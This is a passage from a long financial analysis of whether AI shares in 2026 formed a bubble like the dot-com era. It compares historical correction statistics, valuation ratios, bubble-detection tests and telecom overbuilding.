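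A single crash also makes it impossible to separate causes. After 2000 there was a recession, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Share prices might have kept falling without any of these, or one of them might have turned an ordinary bear market into a crash. Telling which would require a similar crash without these events for comparison, and there isn't one.

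### Falls of 10% since 1928

A larger sample has to include falls that had nothing to do with technology. Kadoa counted 56 slides since 1928 in which the S&P 500 or its predecessor fell at least 6% from a record. In 16 of them (29%), the fall exceeded 15%. Kadoa published the count on 6 November 2026, when the index was just under 6% below its record. Two weeks later the index was 11.6% below its record, so a share based only on slides that reached 10% is more useful.

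Applying the same rule to daily closing prices gives about 26 such slides before 2026. The same 16, or about 60%, went past 15%, and about 12 became bear markets. Four slides, beginning in 1929, 1973, 2000 and 2007, reached losses of 48% or more.

Other counts give different answers. Veiga (2026), in *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, cites the research firm CFRA, which has counted 25 corrections since 1946 that stopped short of a bear market and 14 that became one. An older count from Ned Davis Research, reported in Fox Business' *History of bear markets since 1929*, includes 95 falls of at least 10%, of which 43 reached 15% and 25 reached 20%. The investment blog The Irrelevant Investor, also some years ago, counted only 15 falls of 10% since 1928 and classed ten of them as bear markets.

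| Count | Falls of at least 10% | Reached 15% | Reached 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadoa's rule, closing prices since 1928 | about 26 | 16 (about 60%) | about 12 (about 45%) |
| The Irrelevant Investor, since 1928 | 15 | – | 10 (67%) |
| Ned Davis Research, since 1928 | 95 | 43 (45%) | 25 (26%) |
| CFRA, since 1946 | 39 | – | 14 (36%) |

Most of the disagreement comes from how sources decide when one fall ends and another begins. Kadoa and The Irrelevant Investor count a fall as over only when the index sets a new record. The S&P 500 set no records between September 1929 and September 1954, so by their rule all the slumps and rallies of those 25 years make up one fall. Ned Davis Research must have split such periods into many falls to reach a total near 95. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in 2000. The S&P 500 fell that spring, almost recovered by September, and then fell much further.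 An analyst could count the spring fall as a correction separate from the later bear market, or as the start of a single crash.

The 2026 selloff had reached 11% by 20 November. About six of the slides in the closing-price count stopped before that point, including those of 1955, 1997 and early 2018. About 20 fell at least that far, and about 12 of those became bear markets. So an observer on the evening of 20 November could reasonably have put the chance of a bear market at around half, and the chance of a loss like that of 2000–2002 at around one in five.

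These odds are rough. Even CFRA's 14 out of 39 is compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 52%, and that range assumes that wars, pandemics, oil shocks and technology booms all produce falls in the same way. By 4 December the index had recovered to 6.7% below its record, and it would have to fall another 14% from there to enter a bear market.

If 20 November was the low, the 2026 selloff was a mild and quick correction. On average, the corrections in CFRA's count that did not become bear markets lost 14.1%, took 130 days to reach bottom and another 112 to recover. The average bear market lost 32%. The S&P 500 went through five corrections during the long rise in US shares from 2009 to 2020.

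The speed of the fall may also be somewhat informative. Phillips (2026), in *The Stock Market Just Had Its Worst Week in 19 Months*, looked at 1,411 weeks of prices for the oldest S&P 500 fund and found only eight worse than the week to 20 November. After six of the eight, the fund fell at least another 17% within a year. But it also rose the next week six times, as it did in 2026, and was higher a year later five times. The eight weeks occurred in only five years (2000, 2001, 2008, 2020 and 2025), so several belong to the same crash and there are effectively fewer than eight independent cases.

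There are so many precedents that analysts can usually find one that supports their view. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who thought the selling was panic, told Veiga that it resembled March 2020 and April 2025. Both falls reversed within months, but the S&P 500 first lost 34% in the 2020 fall. David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs said the bubble was popping and prices had much further to fall.

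### Falls from which technology shares recovered

Technology shares have their own record of falls that healed, and much of it comes from the dot-com boom itself. Xu Liang, writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu in August 2026, lists four declines of 13% to 26% in the Nasdaq between 1996 and 1998:

- In 1996, prices of standard memory chips fell and investors worried about excess stock and higher interest rates.
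- In early 1997, the network-equipment maker 3Com warned about its profits during a price war, and its shares fell about 27% in a day.
- In October 1997, the Asian financial crisis spread to Hong Kong and then to markets worldwide.
- In 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the heavily indebted hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed.

The 1998 fall was deeper than Xu's 26%. On 8 October, the Nasdaq closed about 30% below its July high. Fourteen banks and brokers put $3.6 billion into the hedge fund, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. The index was setting records again before the year ended, and by March 2000 it had more than tripled from its October 1998 low.

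Investors who sold during one of these falls because they thought the boom was over missed further gains. The Nasdaq's closing low in October 2002 was above its low of July 1996, so an investor who sold at the bottom of the 1996 fall and stayed out did worse than one who held on through the crash. Because the market had recovered each time, investors learned to buy every fall, which stopped working in 2000.

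Xu argues that the four earlier falls left the industry's funding and orders intact, while in 2000 falling share prices cut off the money that customers were using to buy equipment. This distinction is plausible but easier to apply in hindsight, because few people knew in April 2000 how many orders depended on new funding.

AI shares had also recovered before. Nvidia fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and cheap model, but reached a new record that June. In April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 was down as much as 19% from its peak, the Nasdaq 24% and chip shares 40%, according to Kadoa. Measured from those peaks, the S&P 500 took four months to return to its record, the Nasdaq six and a half months, and chip shares, which had peaked in 2024, about 14 months.

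The recovery from the falls of June and July 2026 was less complete. The Nasdaq had passed 27,000 at the start of June, but UnHerd (2026) noted in mid-July that it had gone sideways since, and that most of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) had been declining since around the end of May. On 28 July the Nasdaq-100 closed 9.5% below its June high. Xu judged that this looked more like the falls of 1996 to 1998 than the one in 2000. He was soon proved right about the broad indexes, as the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite both set records on 6 October. But the Nasdaq's new record was at most about 2% above its June level, and the chip index never regained its 22 June high.

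This is one of the better arguments for Krugman's comparison, because in September 2000 the S&P 500 had also recovered almost completely while the technology shares that led the boom had not. But many other resemblances were possible, and people noticed this one only after prices had fallen again.

In June, the research firm Capital Economics forecast that a last surge would take the S&P 500 to 8,250 by the end of 2026, and that the index would then fall 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility*). The firm was right that shares would rise again before they fell, but the index peaked more than 5% below the target. It then came within about 6% of the predicted low, a year earlier than the forecast implied.

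### Industries that doubled within two years

Most of the 26 slides in the S&P 500 did not follow a boom in one industry. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) makes a better comparison, using only industries whose shares had risen very fast, including those that never crashed. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance, because shares that have risen sharply do not, on average, do badly afterwards.

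"Bubbles for Fama" (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) sorts US companies into 48 industries and identifies every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude simple recoveries from a slump, it also requires a gain of at least 50% over five years. Of the 40 run-ups that qualified, 21 were followed by a crash, defined as a drawdown of at least 40% at any point in the next two years.

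An industry picked at random had a 14% chance of a crash in any two-year period. The chance rose steeply with the size of the run-up.

| Minimum two-year gain, in total and relative to the market | Run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. After a doubling, the average industry gained 7% in the next year and ended the second year about where it had started, because large gains in some industries offset the crashes in others. The crashes were also hard to time. Prices in the industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before they peaked. The method would have picked out computer hardware shares in March 1999, but they more than doubled over the next 17 months before falling 68%.

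After a run-up, industries were more likely to crash if their prices had become more volatile, companies had issued many new shares, newer firms had risen more than older ones, or gains had sped up near the end. Heavy trading was common both in industries that crashed and in those that did not, so it did not help to tell them apart. Sales growth did not help either in the US data, so strong AI revenue does not prove that a crash is unlikely.

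These odds apply while prices are still rising. Once a fall has begun, the more useful figure is how many of the industries that doubled and then dropped by a given amount went on to lose 40%. Greenwood and colleagues list each industry's largest drawdown over the two years, which is enough to work this out.

| Fall already suffered | Went on to lose 40% | Stopped short | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
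| None | 21 | 19 | 53% |
| 10% | 21 | 18 | 54% |
| 20% | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 95% |

All but one of the 40 industries had a 10% fall, so a fall of that size barely helps predict a crash. A crash looks nearly certain only after a 30% fall, when another 14% fall is enough to complete it.

Chip shares were already past that point in November 2026. The chip industry plausibly met the conditions for a run-up, since Micron had risen nearly 800% in a year. If it did, the index's estimated 43% drawdown by 20 November was a crash under this definition. However, the study used monthly prices, and the rebound in late November may have kept the month-end drawdown below 40%. Prices can also recover after a crash of this kind. Chip shares had a 40% drawdown in April 2025 and were setting records again within months.

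The 40 run-ups also represent fewer than 40 separate events. Four of the 21 crashes were parts of the dot-com crash, and another four followed the boom of the late 1920s. Greenwood and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in other countries, where 53 of 107 run-ups crashed. That supports the odds of about one in two, though many countries shared the same booms.

### Testing for explosive growth

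Another approach is to test for a bubble while prices are rising, without waiting for a crash. In *Testing for multiple bubbles*, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) developed a statistical test for explosive growth, in which prices tend to rise faster the higher they get. They applied it to a long history of the S&P 500 and identified the index's well-known booms and collapses, including several that older methods had missed.

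*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple form of the regression behind the test:

$$p_t - p_{t-1} = a + b\,p_{t-1} + c_1(p_{t-1} - p_{t-2}) + \dots + c_k(p_{t-k} - p_{t-k-1}) + e_t$$

Here $p_t$ is usually the logarithm of the share price, or the price relative to dividends, and the left-hand side is its change since the previous period. The constant $a$ allows for steady growth, the terms from $c_1$ to $c_k$ allow recent changes to carry over, and $e_t$ is random noise. The key coefficient is $b$. If it is zero, the level of the price does not affect its next change, which is roughly how economists expect share prices to behave. If it is above zero, a higher price leads to a larger expected rise, so growth tends to accelerate.

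A single estimate of $b$ over many decades could miss a brief boom. For each month, the researchers therefore estimate $b$ over many periods that end in that month but start at different dates, and keep the strongest result. They compare it with a threshold based on the results that ordinary random prices would produce. An explosive episode begins when the result rises above the threshold and ends when it drops back below.

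Researchers agree that the Nasdaq had an explosive episode in the 1990s but not on when it began. An earlier version of the test dated the episode from June 1995 to September 2000. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) adjusted the method for changing volatility and moved the start to April 1995. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran the 2015 test on inflation-adjusted prices from 1975 to 2025 and found an episode only from November 1999 to March 2000, which was significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%.

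An investor who sold at the first start date, in the middle of 1995, would have missed a fivefold rise, while one who sold at the November 1999 start date would have been out only four months before the peak. The end date of September 2000 was late, since the Nasdaq finished that month 27% below its high.

The results conflict more seriously for AI shares. In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) used the 2015 test and found a bubble in the Nasdaq, and in all of the Magnificent Seven except Apple, from December 2022 to January 2025. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), again reports clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven. Sarkar and Wells found no exuberance in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2026, but they did find it in individual companies, including episodes in Alphabet, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC that began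 in autumn 2025 and were continuing when their data ended.

Part of the conflict comes from volatility. AI shares swing widely, and a large swing can look like explosive growth in a test that assumes steady volatility. The older version of the test is not much use as a warning because it gives nearly the same result in different periods. When Sarkar and Wells applied it to 12 large technology companies, it indicated a bubble in 11 of them for 2022–2026, and in 10 of the 11 it could cover for 2018–2020.

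Chen and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that when a major new technology spreads, companies' expected profits can grow explosively for a time, and sensible share prices would do the same. They simulated markets with such a technology and no bubble, and the standard test still detected a bubble in at least 93% of the simulations, when it should have done so in 5%. They then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's rise could be explained by productivity, spending on information technology and patents, and tested the remainder. They found explosive growth in it from December 1999 to March 2000, but not from 2020 to 2025.

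That correction can hide a real bubble. High share prices encourage companies to spend more on technology, and the method then treats the extra spending as a sound reason for the high prices. The authors therefore do not claim to have ruled out speculation in AI shares. Their dot-com result also disappears when the relationship is estimated over some other periods.

The data in all of these studies end before chip shares peaked in June 2026, and so before that autumn's selloff. Even with newer data, the test would not forecast how far prices will fall. Sarkar and Wells found ongoing bubbles in both Micron and Alphabet. Micron then fell by more than half from its 2026 high. Alphabet had its worst day ever in October, but by late November it had become one of the world's three most valuable companies.

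## Were AI shares priced as highly as internet shares in 2000?

AI shares were much cheaper relative to company profits in October 2026 than internet shares had been in March 2000, but the stock market as a whole was far more expensive relative to the US economy. Both were possible because profits had grown much faster than the economy. The argument about an AI bubble is therefore largely about whether those profits will last.

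### Six measures of the two peaks

A price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A share that costs $100 and earns $5 a year has a ratio of 20. The trailing ratio uses the past year's profit, and the forward ratio uses the profit analysts forecast for the next 12 months.

| Measure | March 2000 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, forward ratio | about 25 | about 19 |
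| S&P 500, trailing ratio | about 28 | about 24 |
| Nasdaq-100, forward ratio | 60 to over 80 | probably 20–30 |
| Leading equipment maker, trailing ratio | Cisco, about 200 | Nvidia, at most 50 |
| Shiller's ten-year ratio, S&P 500 | 43 | about 40 |
| Value of all US shares, relative to GDP | about 140% | about 250% |

Most of the 2026 figures are estimates. *Earnings Insight* (2026), a regular report from the financial data company FactSet, gives the S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio as 19.5 on 4 September. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) gives it as 18.7 on 23 October. About 19 is therefore a reasonable estimate for 6 October, when the index set its record. To match the ratio of March 2000 on the same forecasts, the index would have had to be above 10,000.

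The trailing ratio is a rougher estimate. Its earnings figure is the $268 a share that analysts expected S&P 500 companies to earn in 2025, according to FactSet, adjusted for growth of a little over 25% in the first three quarters of 2026.

The Nasdaq-100 figure for 2026 is inferred from the S&P 500, because AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500's value and many of them are also in the Nasdaq-100. If the other half of the S&P 500 traded at 14 to 18 times expected profits, the AI half must have traded at roughly 20 to 30 times for the whole index to average 19. The AI half could have reached 60, the low estimate for the Nasdaq-100 in 2000, only if the other half had traded at about 11. The wider Nasdaq Composite had reached roughly 90 in 1999, according to *Stumbling US stock market raises spectre of dot-com era reckoning* (Wittenstein, Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025).

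Cisco was worth about $550 billion at its peak and earned less than $3 billion a year. Microsoft traded at about 60 times profits and General Electric at about 50. On 14 March 2000 the finance professor Jeremy Siegel warned in *The Wall Street Journal* that several of the largest technology companies cost more than 100 times their profits, which no company of that size had ever gone on to justify. Nvidia, at close to $6 trillion, cost about 50 times its profit of roughly $120 billion for the year to January 2026, and less on its more recent profits. (This takes Nvidia's reported profits at face value, despite the questions about its accounting.)

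The economist Robert Shiller divides the S&P 500 by its average profit over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation, so that one good or bad year has little effect. His ratio peaked at 44 in December 1999. It was about 40 in October 2025 and probably changed little over the next year, because the large profits of 2026 replaced the small ones of 2016 in the ten-year average, which rose about as fast as share prices.

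US shares were worth about $14 trillion in March 2000, when the economy produced about $10 trillion a year. By the start of November 2026 they were worth around $80 trillion, according to *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026), and the economy produced $32–33 trillion a year. S&P 500 companies alone were worth about twice GDP, a higher ratio than the whole market reached in 2000.

### Why the measures disagree

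The ratio of share value to GDP is the product of two other ratios:

$$\frac{\text{share value}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{\text{share value}}{\text{profits}} \times \frac{\text{profits}}{\text{GDP}}$$

Between the two peaks, the ratio of stock market value to GDP rose about 1.8-fold, while the price-earnings ratio fell by about a quarter. Expected profits must therefore have more than doubled relative to GDP. The calculation is rough because it applies the S&P 500's price-earnings ratio to the whole market, but no plausible correction would remove an increase that large.

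Some of the increase has causes other than overpricing. US companies earn part of their profits from sales abroad that are not in US GDP. The ratio also rises whenever a large private company lists its shares, even if no existing share rises in price. Anthropic's debut in November added more than four percentage points.

The price-earnings ratio looks low when profits are temporarily high. If a company's profits double for two years and then fall back, its shares will seem cheapest just before the fall. Forward ratios also rely on profit forecasts, which may be wrong. Shiller's ratio avoids both problems but makes any fast-growing company look expensive. Nvidia earned less than $2 billion in the year to January 2017, so its ten-year average profit is a poor guide to a business that now earns more than that in a week.

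Comparing the forward ratio with Shiller's shows how unusually high expected profits were. In October 2026 analysts expected the S&P 500 to earn about 2.1 times its ten-year average, up from about 1.7 times in March 2000.

The price-to-sales ratio shows the same thing, because it does not depend on the profit margin, the portion of sales a company keeps as profit. *These Growth Stocks are Still Cheap* reports that the S&P 500's forward price-to-sales ratio was near a 20-year high, even though its forward price-earnings ratio had fallen a good deal over the year. The two ratios differed because profit margins were high. FactSet (2026) found that the margin for the third quarter of 2026 was the second highest in more than 15 years. If a company that keeps $15 of every $100 in sales trades at 19 times profits, and its margin drops to $10 while the ratio stays at 19, its share price falls by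 a third.

Forecasts of how far shares could fall can depend heavily on the measure used. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, estimated that a return to the market's historical average price-earnings ratio would reduce its value by around $40 trillion, or half. He added in *The AI Bubble Monitor* (2026) that the loss would be larger if profits also fell back towards their share of GDP a quarter of a century ago. But the forward ratio was already at its ten-year average in October, so a return to that average would have required no fall in prices. A return to its 15-year average of 17.6 would have meant a fall of about 7%. Shiller's ratio was 40 and has averaged about 17 since 1881, so a return to that average would mean a fall of nearly 60%. Baker's $40 trillion figure makes sense only on a measure that relies heavily on past profits.

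### Krugman's argument from the size of the economy

Krugman relied on the ratio of the US stock market's total value to GDP, often called the Buffett indicator, because it doesn't require a forecast of demand for AI. He did not think he understood the technology or the markets well enough to make one. He estimated that the ratio was well above its dot-com peak at the end of September 2026. The ratio covers all US shares, but he treated it as a fair guide to AI shares because AI-related companies accounted for most of its rise in recent years.

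Krugman then considered whether AI could justify such prices by speeding up economic growth, which would make shares look less expensive against future GDP. If share prices stayed the same, GDP would have to grow by nearly 80% to bring the ratio from 250% down to 140%. That would take about 12 years if GDP in current dollars grew 5% a year, and between seven and eight years if it grew 8%. Krugman noted that productivity growth was only slightly above its 20-year average, though he accepted that the gains from AI might come later.

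Alternatively, AI might move income from workers to the owners of capital. He took this more seriously, because workers' share of national income had already fallen and AI needs a lot of equipment per worker. For the sake of argument, he assumed both faster growth and a larger profit share.

Even then, he argued, the share prices of today's leading AI companies make sense only if those companies collect the profits, and he doubted they would. In his view, investors valued the companies that run the largest data centers as though each would earn high profits for decades, like Microsoft, when some might turn out like WorldCom, the telephone company that went bankrupt in 2002.

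The argument depends mostly on this last step. Calculating the ratio to GDP doesn't require a forecast, but calling it a bubble does, because a permanently larger profit share would justify a permanently higher ratio. The history of the internet supports Krugman's doubt. Online business became as important as the optimists of 2000 expected, yet many of that year's leaders gained little from it. Sun Microsystems, which made the servers that ran many websites, lost around 95% of its value. Google was still a small private company in 2000, and Facebook did not exist. But Amazon and Microsoft were already large listed companies and eventually made enormous profits, so being an early leader was not a disadvantage in itself.

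### Competition from cheap models

Krugman pointed to Baker for evidence that AI profits will not last. In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), Baker argued that AI is too cheap to support companies worth trillions. Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers, and Baker thought these were good enough for the great majority of tasks.

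AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. Leading US models cost $10 to $40 per million tokens of output, and leading Chinese ones $0.28 to $6, according to figures Baker took from an answer by Google's Gemini. A million tokens, enough for about 75 papers of 20 pages each, would cost 47 cents on one of Alibaba's small models.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to small models for about 50 cents per million tokens. Baker calculated that $500 billion in yearly revenue at that price would require a billion billion tokens, about as much text as 75 trillion papers. That is more than 9,000 papers a year for every person on Earth, and he found such demand implausible.

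The sum is correct, but papers are a poor unit for it. Software agents generate large amounts of text that no person reads, as they plan, write code and check their own work. Google reported in October 2025 that its products were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Baker's total is about 64 times what Google would process in a year at that rate, which is not obviously impossible for the whole industry over a decade.

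The price per token doesn't determine what customers will pay, because a model that finishes a difficult job at the first attempt can be worth far more than a cheap one that fails. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion is also hard to reconcile with Baker's claim that almost nobody has a use for frontier models.

Baker's argument about the profits that share prices require is stronger. Anthropic's IPO valued it at $1.414 trillion. For an investor to earn 10% a year for ten years, with no dividends, the company must be worth about $3.7 trillion by 2036. At 20 times profits, it would need to earn about $180 billion a year. If it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, that requires more than $700 billion in yearly revenue. Baker says the two companies need over a trillion dollars in revenue to be profitable, which is higher than this estimate for Anthropic but in the same range.

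Baker made a similar calculation for Nvidia. If its shareholders expect returns of 15% or 20% a year, its profits in 2036 would have to be 25% or 30% of all corporate profits to justify the share price. But US shares have historically returned about 10% a year, and if shareholders expected only that, much smaller profits would justify the price.

Chinese shares offer some support for his view, since investors evidently were not convinced that popular AI products would lead to large profits. China's index of AI and technology shares had fallen 40% by late October 2026, even as Chinese models gained market share worldwide. Before the fall, the companies in that index had been worth only $1.2 trillion, compared with well over $25 trillion for all AI-related companies.

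Cheap models would most directly threaten the developers that sell access to their own models. A company that rents out computers can still earn money from running anybody's model, and lower prices may increase use enough to raise the demand for chips. The businesses that buy AI would gain from lower prices, so total profits might hold up even if profits at the AI companies fell. That would help the owner of an index fund somewhat, though the fund would still have almost half its money in the companies whose profits fell.

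### The case that AI shares were reasonably priced

Profits are also the main evidence on the other side. Many dot-com companies had little revenue and no realistic way to make money, while the largest AI companies of 2026 had established customers and substantial profits, as Stevenson pointed out. By March 2000 at least 13 members of the Nasdaq-100 had spent more cash than they took in over the previous year, including Amazon and the mobile phone company Nextel. With no profits to measure, some analysts valued websites by "mouse clicks" and "eyeballs". In 2025, by contrast, analysts expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to have $234 billion of free cash flow left between them after some $300 billion of capital spending, Wittenstein and colleagues reported. (Spending has since grown much faster than that cash.)

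Unlike the rise before the 2000 peak, the rise in share prices in the year before the 2026 peak also came from higher expected profits. Between April and late October 2025, the S&P 500 had gained 38% while expected profits rose only 7%, which took the forward ratio to 23.1, not far below its level in March 2000. If that had continued, the market would have strongly resembled that of 2000. But from the start of 2026 to the October record, expected profits rose much faster than prices. They were up 31% by around mid-October, when the index had gained 13.3%, according to Yardeni Research figures cited by EconoTimes. AP's *US stocks rise to a record on expectations for companies* (2026) attributed the record to hopes of higher profits.

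If anything, analysts had been too cautious. In October 2025 they expected S&P 500 companies to earn about $305 a share in 2026. A year later they expected more than $400 a share over the following 12 months.

By 5 November, the S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio had fallen to 17.7, its lowest for three years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Based on the same profit forecasts, it was about 16.6 at the close on 20 November. At the end of 2000, after the first phase of the dot-com crash, it was still about 22. Investors who bought the index at the 20 November close therefore paid about a quarter less for each dollar of expected profit than those who bought at the end of 2000.

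AI share prices were modest relative to profits, which is evidence against a bubble. Those who believe there was a bubble usually answer that the profits came from the boom itself.

High profits did not protect shareholders in 2000. Cisco, Intel and Microsoft were all profitable, but their shares had cost too much. Microsoft's shares did not get back to their 1999 high until October 2016, although its yearly profit had nearly doubled by then. Cisco's took until December 2025. In 2026, profitable businesses outside AI gave only modest protection during the worst week of the selloff. Amazon and Microsoft lost about 7.5% each, a little less than the S&P 500, but Alphabet lost 10.3% and Meta 12.6%, according to *The AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026). Baker acknowledged that Alphabet's fall undermined his view that such companies could come out of the boom largely unhurt. Oracle, which has no comparably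 profitable second business, was down 48% for the year.

### Profits that depend on a boom

In a boom, equipment makers can report large profits before anyone knows whether the equipment will pay for itself. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on AI chips that last five years, and the chipmaker makes a $55 billion profit on the sale. The chipmaker reports all $55 billion in the first year. The buyer spreads its cost over the chips' life, so its profit falls by only $20 billion that year. The two companies' combined profit for the year therefore rises by $35 billion, even if the chips have not yet brought in any revenue.

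In each of the next four years, the buyer deducts another $20 billion. While spending keeps growing, the chipmaker's new profits exceed these deductions. If spending stops, the chipmaker's profit disappears but the buyer's deductions continue. An index that contains both companies therefore looks more profitable during the boom than it will on average over the life of the chips.

Equipment makers' profits collapsed in a similar way after 2000. Cisco's sales fell 30% in a single quarter in early 2001, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold stock. That August, *The Wall Street Journal* calculated that companies on the Nasdaq had lost $148 billion in 12 months, slightly more than their total profit over the previous five years.

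The forward price-earnings ratio of March 2000 therefore turned out to be far too low. Analysts then expected the S&P 500 to earn about $61 a share over the next year. In 2001 it earned about $39, even before deducting many one-off losses, so someone who bought at the peak had paid 39 times that year's profits, compared with 25 times the forecast. If profits fell short of the October 2026 forecasts by the same proportion, the ratio at that peak would have been about 30, which would be expensive but still less so than in 2000.

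It is hard to say how much of the 2026 profit was temporary. Yardeni singled out chipmakers as a source of the optimism about profits and questioned how long AI demand and chipmakers' power to raise prices could last. Memory-chip makers are the clearest case, since a shortage had pushed up their prices and high prices encourage new factories. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that share valuations depended on very ambitious forecasts for AI companies, and that deals in which suppliers finance their own customers made it hard to tell how much of the demand was genuine.

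Profits were also growing outside the biggest technology companies. For the third quarter of 2026, the Magnificent Seven reported slower profit growth than the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, according to FactSet. This is only partly reassuring, because the 493 include Micron, Broadcom and many other suppliers to data centers. There were also signs that forecasts had moved closer to actual profits. By 23 October, when about a quarter of companies had reported, profits had beaten forecasts by 2.1%. Over the previous five years, they had beaten them by an average of 7.5% by the end of each reporting season.

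### Why a steep fall need not prove a bubble

Share prices can halve for good reasons if they depend on profits far in the future. Suppose a company will pay a dividend $D$ next year, its dividends will grow at a rate $g$ for ever, and investors require a yearly return $r$. Discounting each dividend back to today and adding them up gives the share price $P$:

$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{D(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

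The price is therefore $1/(r-g)$ times next year's dividend. With $r$ at 10% and $g$ at 9%, a share is worth 100 times that dividend. If investors cut their growth forecast to 8%, it is worth 50 times, so a one-point change in a forecast that nobody could have made accurately halves the price. For a slow-growing company, cutting $g$ from 4% to 3% lowers the price by only 14%.

The formula also implies that uncertainty about growth can raise a share's price. A share in a company certain to grow at 8% is worth 50 times its dividend. If growth is instead equally likely to be 7% or 9%, the share is worth 33 times its dividend in the first case and 100 times in the second, an average of about 67. The average is higher than 50 because 9% growth would add more to the share's value than 7% growth would subtract. If investors later learn that growth will be 7%, the price halves, even though they were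 rational throughout.

Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi developed this into a theory of the dot-com boom in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006). They concluded that there was not necessarily a bubble. No company can outgrow the economy forever, so in their model a company earns unusually high profits only until competitors arrive, at a date nobody knows. They calculated how uncertain investors must have been about future profitability to pay the prices of March 2000, and found a level that was high but, in their view, plausible. The same uncertainty would make prices swing violently, as Nasdaq prices did. In their account, prices fell after March 2000 because companies' profitability dropped sharply and investors lowered their expectations.

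One objection is that nobody can observe the uncertainty directly. Pastor and Veronesi inferred it from the prices they wanted to explain, and with enough uncertainty almost any price would fit the model. Their comparison with the size of the price swings partly answers this, but speculation makes prices swing too. The theory also works best when investors accept a small extra return for owning shares instead of safe bonds. In early 2000 the US government's inflation-protected bonds paid about 4% a year above inflation, so investors had a good safe alternative and must have accepted very little extra return for owning shares.

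Other economists found prices that no forecast of growth could justify. On 2 March 2000, the network-equipment maker 3Com sold a small part of Palm, its handheld-computer business, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, who would receive about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $142, but it closed at $81.81. Investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com, a business with plenty of cash and little debt, at about minus $60 a share. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler concluded that optimists had bid Palm up while others found it too hard to bet against the stock.

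*A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that shares in companies that changed their names to include ".com" gained an average of 74 percentage points more than comparable shares in the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the companies did much business online.

These cases are strong evidence that small internet companies, and shares that few people could borrow and sell short, were mispriced. They are weaker evidence about Cisco, Microsoft and Intel, which made up far more of the Nasdaq's value, so Pastor and Veronesi could be largely right about the index even if they are wrong about Palm.

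Their theory fits the 2026 selloff less easily, because prices were lower relative to profits than in 2000. If an AI company is priced at 30 times the cash it pays to shareholders and $r$ is 10%, its price implies growth of about 6.7% a year for ever. For its shares to lose 43%, as chip shares had by about 20 November, investors would have to cut that forecast to about 4.2%. A cut of 2.5 points is much harder to explain by ordinary news than a cut of one point. Investors may instead have concluded that current profits were too high to last, or wanted a larger return for taking the risk.

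In early November, analysts were still raising their profit estimates for the fourth quarter, even though chip shares were already more than a third below their high. The estimates do not show whether investors had stopped believing the forecasts or were no longer willing to pay as much for the same profits.

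## Is AI spending paid for and used as telecom spending was?

AI spending was only partly like telecom spending in how it was paid for and used. Telecom companies in the late 1990s borrowed heavily to build networks, and most of their fiber was idle when prices collapsed. Most AI spending in 2026 came from very profitable companies whose sales of computing were still growing fast. But that autumn several of them were spending more cash than they earned, and some AI suppliers were funding their own customers, as telecom suppliers had done.

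### How the telecom build-out failed

In 1996, as millions of people were starting to use the web, a new US law opened the telephone business to more competition. Companies raced to build networks of optical fiber, glass threads that carry data as pulses of light. They laid $90 billion worth of fiber-optic cable between 1997 and 2001, according to the Dallas Fed (2002), a regional arm of the US central bank. They expected people to want television, music and live video over the internet, but that demand came years too late for most of the builders.

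Many plans relied on a claim from WorldCom, which ran a large part of the internet's main network, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Traffic had briefly grown about that fast around 1995, but afterwards it roughly doubled each year. Over four years, doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by 16. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the US telecom regulator, told a conference covered by Knowledge at Wharton that some people had thought demand would be infinite and tried to build for it.

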